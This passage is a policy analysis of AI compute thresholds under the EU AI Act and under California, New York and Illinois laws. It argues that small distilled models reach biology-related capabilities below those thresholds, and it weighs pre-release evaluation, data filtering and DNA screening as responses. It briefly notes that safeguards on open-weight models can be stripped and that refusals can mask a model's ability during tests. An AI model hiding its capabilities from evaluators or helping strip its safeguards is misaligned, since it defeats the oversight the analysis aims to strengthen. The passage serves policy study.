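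The Commission can also change the thresholds, and Article 51 requires it to do so when technical progress, such as more efficient algorithms, makes this necessary. The EU could therefore lower the compute threshold without rewriting the Act. The Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators by the same procedure.

### The Commission's indicator of 10^23

The lower level of duties covers far more small models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose this figure as typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data. It had proposed a lower threshold but dropped it because the examples used to support it included models that universities and non-profits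 had trained only for research.

Every small model in the table above was trained with at least six times the indicator's 10^23 FLOP. Even Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model of its family, used about 1.3 × 10^23. The 6.9-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch used only 2.3 × 10^22, which is below the indicator.

The indicator has exceptions in both directions. A model above it is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, and a model below it can in exceptional cases qualify if it competently performs a wide range of tasks. The guidelines are not binding on providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

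Providers of open-weight models have lighter duties if the model's licence meets the Act's conditions for free and open-source release. They do not have to supply technical documentation to the authorities or to companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, so crossing 10^25 FLOP would add more duties for the provider of an open model than for the provider of a closed one.

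### The one-third rule for modified models

Because DeepSeek built its student model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, the company counts as a "downstream modifier" under the guidelines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. It then has to document only its own changes and new training data. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the rule applies only to modifiers other than the original provider.

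A third of Qwen2.5 32B's original training compute is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on another 6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's distillation used about 13 billion tokens over three passes, less than 1/400 of that number.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also gives the limit as fixed amounts, a third of 10^23 for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk. The lower amount, 3.3 × 10^22, is about 13 times what DeepSeek used. An outside company that repeated Alibaba's 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning would come closer, at almost 80%. The overview also warns that anyone who crosses the limit with a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties that go with it.

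The one-third figure is only an indication of whether a change is significant. Technology's Legal Edge describes the test as a case-by-case judgement of how much the modification changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Distillation can greatly improve capability with very little compute; one example is the gain of 12.6 points on GPQA Diamond. The European Commission could therefore, in theory, treat a distilled model as new even if its developer used less than a third of the original compute. In practice, the Commission describes the limit as high and says most fine-tuning will not reach it.

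### California's SB 53

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) became law in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the act defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

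A developer of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, must publish a report when it releases the model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. These duties apply only to a company's frontier models, so the company does not have to publish a release report for a small model trained with far fewer operations.

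Under the definition, a distilled model has its own original training run, so its total is its own pre-training plus its fine-tuning. A model made by removing parts of a large model and retraining the rest looks more like a material modification of a preceding model, so the large model's training run would arguably count. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which derives from a closed Meta model, could fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how Meta made it and how much compute the closed model took.

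California's legislature found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary. It wanted to avoid burdening such companies for now. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which models the definition covers. Including a teacher model's compute would make verification harder when the teacher is closed.

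### New York's lost distillation clause

Of the three states, only New York's legislature passed a frontier-model law with an explicit rule on distillation. The first version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models made from them by "knowledge distillation". Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that this meant using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The clause applied only if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

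New York replaced the RAISE Act's text with a version that the governor signed on 27 March 2026 and that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the distillation rule. The amendment also removed a requirement that a frontier model must have cost more than $100 million in compute.

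The new definition of a frontier model in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* nearly matches California's. It counts compute from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, and does not mention distillation. The revenue threshold for the stricter duties is also $500 million.

The original clause would not have covered the small models in the table anyway. A teacher had to reach a compute threshold of 10^26 to count as a frontier model. DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of that, and Qwen3's two teachers were also far below it. The $5 million minimum cost would also have excluded the small models. DeepSeek's distillation of Qwen2.5 32B took about 1,800 chip-hours at the rate used above. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $3,600, or roughly 1/1,400 of the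 minimum.

At the same price, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, as much as the whole training of Qwen2.5 32B. The clause would have applied only to distillation on the scale of a full pre-training run. A developer could have used a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to write a few hundred thousand solutions for a small student model without being covered by the clause.

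### Illinois' SB 315

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model the same way California's law does, with the same rule for fine-tuning and no mention of distillation. Companies above the revenue limit must file disclosure statements from January 2027. From January 2028, they must also publish risk frameworks and pay for annual independent audits. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

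Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a model's original developer would not have been responsible for a version modified by an unaffiliated person. That person would have become a frontier developer only if the modified version met the definition. The enacted definition of a frontier developer omits this rule, so it is less clear who would be responsible if an outside company fine-tuned an open-weight model that was already above 10^26 operations.

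This gap does not affect current small models. The original training and the distillation of the 32-billion-parameter R1 student total about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, one twenty-eighth of the state threshold, so the model falls below the threshold even if the law combines the two companies' work.

California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report serious safety incidents with less capable models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027. It also reports that the state laws apply to developers anywhere in the world whose models people in those states can use. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek would therefore have duties for a model above the threshold.

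### The revoked federal order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues note.

The lower compute threshold would not have applied to the small language models, because the order set it for specialised models that work directly with biological sequences. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B with seven times that much compute, but mainly on general text and code.

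A later federal order set up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" without setting a compute threshold. According to Crowell & Moring, the order let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to include.

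## What the lag implies for oversight triggered by compute

A compute threshold can catch a hazardous capability when it first appears in a very large model, but it usually misses a small model that reaches the same capability a year or two later. None of the small models with published biology scores took more than 10^25 operations to train. How much this weakens the thresholds depends on how long the lag is and what other oversight applies to the small model.

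### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the thresholds as an initial filter that selects models for notification, testing and risk assessment. It does not claim that compute measures risk, and it argues that the test results, not the compute figure, should generally determine which safeguards a model needs.

Compute is a practical trigger for oversight because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. It is easy to calculate, and a company that rents out chips can check the figure without learning how the model works. The threshold is hard to evade because using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model. It also spares small companies, since compute is expensive.

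Later papers add to the case for compute triggers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can do training runs of 10^26 operations, and only once or twice a year. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a rough measure is good enough when the duty is light. If developers only have to register their models, a company included by mistake does some unnecessary paperwork. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for compute over capability tests as the main trigger because tests cannot detect dangers nobody has thought of.

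If a harmless model is above the compute threshold, later tests can show that it is harmless and the regulator can drop the extra duties. But nobody has to test a hazardous model below the threshold, so those tests can't correct the mistake. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and they expect other regulation to deal with part of the problem. The defence of thresholds therefore depends heavily on rules unrelated to compute when it comes to small distilled models.

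### How well compute predicts capability

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. Much of her evidence comes from small models. On the public Open LLM Leaderboard, the best scores for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Hooker attributes such gains to better data, distillation and other methods that add little or no training compute. She also notes that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP as a threshold.

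Comparisons by parameter count can exaggerate Hooker's point, because training a small model on a lot of text may take as much compute as training a large one on little. But Qwen3 32B matched GPT-4 on WMDP-Bio with about a third of the estimated training compute, which supports Hooker's point without relying on parameter counts.

Distillation further widens the gap between compute and capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it among the ways a developer could get comparable capabilities while staying below a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If distillation were worth a fivefold increase, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, trained with a total of 3.6 × 10^24 operations, would perform like a model trained with 1.8 × 10^25, which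 is above the EU threshold.

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total and many different companies may fine-tune the same model, which would make it impractical to measure compute again each time. This is a reasonable way to measure compute, but it cannot show how distillation affects a model's capability.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a similar problem with compute used after training. Someone could run a model below the threshold for much longer on each task, until it performs like a model above the threshold. A law could not easily count this compute, because the amount depends on how each user runs the model. But a model at GPT-4's level might not be able to make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase in this compute. In biology, the problem is greater for some tasks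 than for others. Longer reasoning added at most 1.6 points on WMDP-Bio in the Shanghai lab's tests, but much more on protein toxicity.

Hooker agrees with Heim and Koessler that compute is a crude measure of risk, but they disagree about whether it is still useful for deciding which models to examine first. The biology scores give each side some support. The highest scores still come from the largest developers, so compute is still a reasonable guide to where new capabilities will appear. But a score that only a frontier model could reach two years ago no longer implies a large amount of compute.

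### Why large developers reach a capability first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how a capability can spread while the leading developers stay ahead. Better chips and training methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance (the access effect). They also let a company with a large budget reach a higher level (the performance effect). Smaller developers therefore gain capabilities that the largest developers already had, while the largest discover new ones.

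The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. At $2 per chip-hour and the earlier rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, training a language model with 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. A developer that needs only 1.8 × 10^24 operations pays about $2.5 million. Distilling an existing open model costs even less, about $3,600 for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student.

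Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing large developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. They define the "critical period" as the time between a large developer discovering a harmful capability and that capability reaching malicious or careless users. During this period, the developer can warn the government, and others can prepare defences.

Biology may be a difficult case for this plan. In cybersecurity, a developer can use its best model to find software vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so strongly that a better model is not an adequate defence.

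The leaders' advantage also shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. WMDP-Bio scores show this pattern, but the ceiling is probably a limit of the test, since frontier scores on the Virology Capabilities Test are still rising. FutureHouse's small Aviary agents are an exception to the usual lag because they matched frontier agents on narrow tasks without a long delay.

### How fast the compute for a fixed capability falls

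In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) reports published estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold each year. The estimates differ partly because some cover only pre-training, while higher ones can also include everything that helps later developers catch up, such as distillation and better post-training.

A 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, led by Anson Ho, found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year.

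Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, later estimated a sixfold fall. They combined about 40 benchmarks into one capability scale and related it to training compute:

C = k × log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the benefit of additional compute and b is the quality of the training methods. To find k, they compared Llama models of the same generation, which share a training recipe but differ in compute. The average was k = 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

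e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9.

The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only three generations of four models each. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall, and Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold fall. If additional compute seems to help less, the calculation attributes more of the progress to better methods.

The table compares the estimates. The second row from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* follows the models with the best training methods at each date, which are not always the most capable ones.

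| Estimate | Quantity that falls | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | pre-training compute, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | training compute | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, best training methods | training compute | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | price of running open models at a fixed GPQA Diamond score, without the effect of cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |

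The last row measures the cost of using a model, so it supports the lower training estimates only indirectly.

None of these rates describes small distilled models directly. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because the compute of the final training run does not include the teacher's contribution. A single yearly rate may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend strongly on compute. It suggests that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could be explained by the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and by a better balance between model size and training data. The gains from both changes vary with scale, so a rate measured on frontier models may not hold for small ones.

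### The window between the large and the small model

If the compute for a capability falls r-fold each year, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

months = 12 × ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln r.

Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^25 operations. If the compute needed to reproduce it falls threefold each year, a developer can do so with 1.8 × 10^24 operations after about 19 months. If it falls sixfold each year, this takes about 11 and a half months. Alibaba used close to 1.8 × 10^24 operations to train Qwen3 8B. The table adds other rates and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model trained with much less compute.

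| Yearly fall | From 10^25 to Qwen3 8B's compute | From 10^25 to Qwen3-30B-A3B's compute | From 10^26 to Qwen3 8B's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 19 months | 30 months | 44 months |
| 6-fold | 11 months | 18 months | 27 months |
| 9-fold | 9 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 8 months | 12 months |

One biology result provides a rough check on published estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given score falls. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations. Qwen2.5 32B came within a point of GPT-4's WMDP-Bio score 18 months later with 3.6 × 10^24, which implies a 3.1-fold fall each year. The same calculation gives a 2.4-fold fall for QwQ-32B, which started from the same pre-trained model as Qwen2.5 32B and exceeded GPT-4's score after 24 months. Both figures are near the low end of the published estimates, as expected on a test where distillation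 and reasoning training help little. They depend on an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute and on scores from different testers, and they could be too low if an untested model had reached the same score with less compute.

A window of 11 to 19 months is short compared with the time it takes to build a defence. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year after the governor signed its first version, and drafting and negotiation came before that. Even with exceptional speed and enormous funding, the first COVID-19 vaccine to complete large trials received authorisation about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. A similar effort that began on the day the capability appeared would take the whole window at the sixfold rate, and would leave about eight months for production and distribution at the threefold rate.

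The usable time is shorter than the lag because the developer first has to discover the capability and report it. Large open models shorten it further for anyone who can rent data-centre chips, since these models trail the frontier by roughly 3 to 8 months on general tests. Once a small model catches up, users no longer need to rent chips, so hosting companies lose the chance to notice misuse or refuse service. The time is therefore more useful for expanding existing defences than for designing new ones.

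### Lower or moving thresholds

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that training compute thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. If more efficient training makes models below the threshold dangerous, the threshold has to be lowered.

A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B and Qwen2.5 32B, but would miss Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. A threshold of 10^23 would cover all five, and therefore the R1 distillations built on two of them. But the European Commission already uses 10^23 to identify ordinary general-purpose models, so the separate category for higher-risk models would lose its purpose. If the EU lowered its 10^25 threshold in step with efficiency, the threshold would reach 10^23 after about 50 months at the threefold annual rate or 31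 months at the sixfold rate.

Lowering compute thresholds would quickly increase the number of regulated models, which is expected to grow even if the thresholds stay the same. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower thresholds but also to raise them, since testing may show that models just above the line pose little risk, and cheaper computing brings smaller companies into scope.

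Some proposed international agreements are much stricter. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which specify thresholds. The strictest would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, license or monitor it above 10^22, and prohibit post-training above 10^23. DeepSeek's distillation of Qwen2.5 32B, at about 2.6 × 10^21 operations, would fall below all three limits. The agreement would still have prevented the distilled model, because Alibaba could not have trained Qwen2.5 32B. Such a rule would stop a large part of current AI development, much more than just small models that know about biology.

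Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year. If it used compute alone, the threshold would rise with the frontier and leave small models further below. She also recommends a risk index that combines several measures, including performance, which could cover a small distilled model with high scores.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, regulators cannot recall them by setting a new threshold. Barnett classifies the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

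### Triggers based on capability tests

A rule based on test scores would cover a small distilled model regardless of its compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that compute and capability thresholds serve different functions, and that capability tracks risk more closely than compute does, though still imperfectly. The EU can already designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10^24 operations.

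The choice of test matters. A trigger set at GPT-4's WMDP-Bio score of 81.6% would include Qwen3 32B and exclude Qwen2.5 32B, which scored 0.9 points less. This difference is smaller than the test's standard error of about 1.1 points. The Virology Capabilities Test separates strong models better, but it has no published scores for small models, so regulators have no basis for setting a threshold.

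The trigger would also need an absolute score, because a rule that compares each model with the current frontier would exclude a small model that has reached the hazardous level frontier models reached last year. The tests would also have to measure what a model can do when it does not refuse, because refusals can hide almost all of its ability, as they did in OpenAI's long-form test of gpt-oss-120b.

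Heim and Koessler argue that capability tests cannot serve as a first filter for regulators, because the tests are difficult to run and come too late to influence training. For open models, a rule could combine compute and capability triggers. Models above a low compute threshold, such as 10^23 FLOP, would take a short, standard test before release, and only those with high scores would need a full evaluation. This would cover most small distilled models at moderate cost, provided the compute total includes the original pre-training.

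### Duties on developers instead of models

A law could instead apply to companies whose AI spending or revenue exceeds a set amount, and cover every model they release. California's revenue threshold does not do this, because it adds duties only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Such a law would apply to small models from large companies, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B. It would fit Pilz and colleagues' argument that large developers encounter new capabilities first, and it would let one risk-management process cover a family of models. It would also apply to many harmless models, so the duties for each small release would have to be light.

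Oversight triggered by compute would miss distillation by small groups. Almost any university department or small company could afford a training run as short as s1-32B's. A law could make the original developer consider what others might do with its open weights, but the developer cannot control what they do after release.

### Evaluation before the release of weights

RAND's testing confirmed that safeguards on open-weight models can be removed cheaply, so an evaluation based on refusals is a poor guide to the long-term risk. It is more useful to test what the model could do without safeguards, while the developer can still decide not to release it.

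Evaluation practices designed for closed models do not account for what users can do with downloaded weights. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes practices suited to the risks of open weights and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met the paper's first four criteria, and most met none.

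A rule requiring evaluation before release would cover a small distilled model if it applied to every open release, or at least to the strongest model in each family. Testing only the larger of two models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, is a reasonable way to save effort if the smaller one is weaker at every relevant task. It is less safe when someone has trained the smaller model for a particular task, as FutureHouse did.

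The requirement would still have little effect on a developer who publishes anonymously or from a country that does not enforce it. One developer's caution also does not stop another from releasing a similar model.

### Filtering the pre-training data

Filtering is meant to keep a model from learning hazardous material at all. In the experiment whose WMDP-Bio scores were mentioned earlier, O'Brien and colleagues compared several models with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program first checked the documents for terms on a blocklist, and more than 90% of them passed. Because many of the flagged documents were harmless biology, a small language model could then be used to select which ones to remove.

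The stricter version of the filter skipped the second step and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. The milder version used the second step in the final phase and removed about 5% of the documents there.

The filtered models knew much less about the target topics. When the test did not list the answer options, they scored no better than chance on WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities. They then trained the models on up to about 300 million more tokens of related scientific text, over 10,000 steps, to see whether the knowledge would return. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. In a further experiment, adding deliberately false documents did not convincingly improve the results.

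The second step of the filter took less than 1% of the training compute. The compute for this step depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model, so its share would be about 0.2% for a dense model with 33 billion parameters and about 2% for a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters.

Filtering a base model's training data would probably also limit the hazardous knowledge of a small model distilled from it, because the student starts with the base model's knowledge. If Alibaba had filtered the data for Qwen2.5, the R1 distillation built on it would have started without most of the filtered knowledge. DeepSeek's science and engineering examples come to about 50 million tokens, or 150 million over three passes. The filtered models withstood training on twice that much related text, and most of DeepSeek's examples probably had nothing to do with hazardous biology.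 This is an inference, because O'Brien and colleagues did not report a test of distillation from an unfiltered teacher. A teacher could pass on far more through the trillions of synthetic tokens that some developers now use in pre-training, unless they filter those too.

There are other reasons to be cautious about filtering. The filtered models could still use hazardous information if someone supplied it with the question, and none of the defences in the experiment withstood every combination of attacks. Even the unfiltered model scored far below Qwen3 32B on WMDP-Bio, so the experiment does not show whether a model much better at reasoning could work out some of the missing knowledge. Filtering also helps only with future models, because the weights of Qwen3 and its predecessors are already public.

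### Limits on distilling closed models

Companies that run closed models can forbid customers from training other models on the outputs, hide the models' intermediate reasoning, and look for accounts that collect unusually many answers. These measures make large-scale distillation harder, but s1-32B needed only 1,000 solutions from a closed Google model. Those were chosen from about 59,000, which is still a small number compared with normal commercial use.

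Limits on closed models would not have affected the R1 distillations or Qwen3, because DeepSeek and Alibaba used their own models as teachers. Anyone can now use an open reasoning model as a teacher without asking a company for access. Such limits would therefore matter mainly in the first few months after a capability appears, before any open model has it.

Limits on distillation would probably have only a small effect on hazardous knowledge. In the available comparisons, distillation produced large gains on GPQA Diamond but no clear gain on WMDP-Bio. Limits would therefore slow the spread of reasoning skills more than that of stored facts about biology.

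### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening applies to a later step than any of the other measures. Companies that make DNA to order compare the requested sequences with those of dangerous organisms and can check who the customer is. Screening would apply to the model's user rather than the model, whether the advice came from a small distilled model, a frontier model or a textbook.

Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, describes information from a model as one small step on a long path to an attack. In an interview with RAND, she set out a four-layer defence: controlling access to information, controlling access to materials such as DNA, detecting misuse early, and responding rapidly, which includes identifying the attacker. She expects model safeguards to stop some lone actors but not a state with a weapons programme.

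Screening covers only the suppliers that take part, and more capable models may help people get around it, as the results of SecureBio's ABC-Bench suggest. Suppliers therefore need to improve their checks as models improve. They can use tests of new frontier models to find where the checks fail, and the lag gives them some months to fix those gaps before the same ability is available on a home computer.
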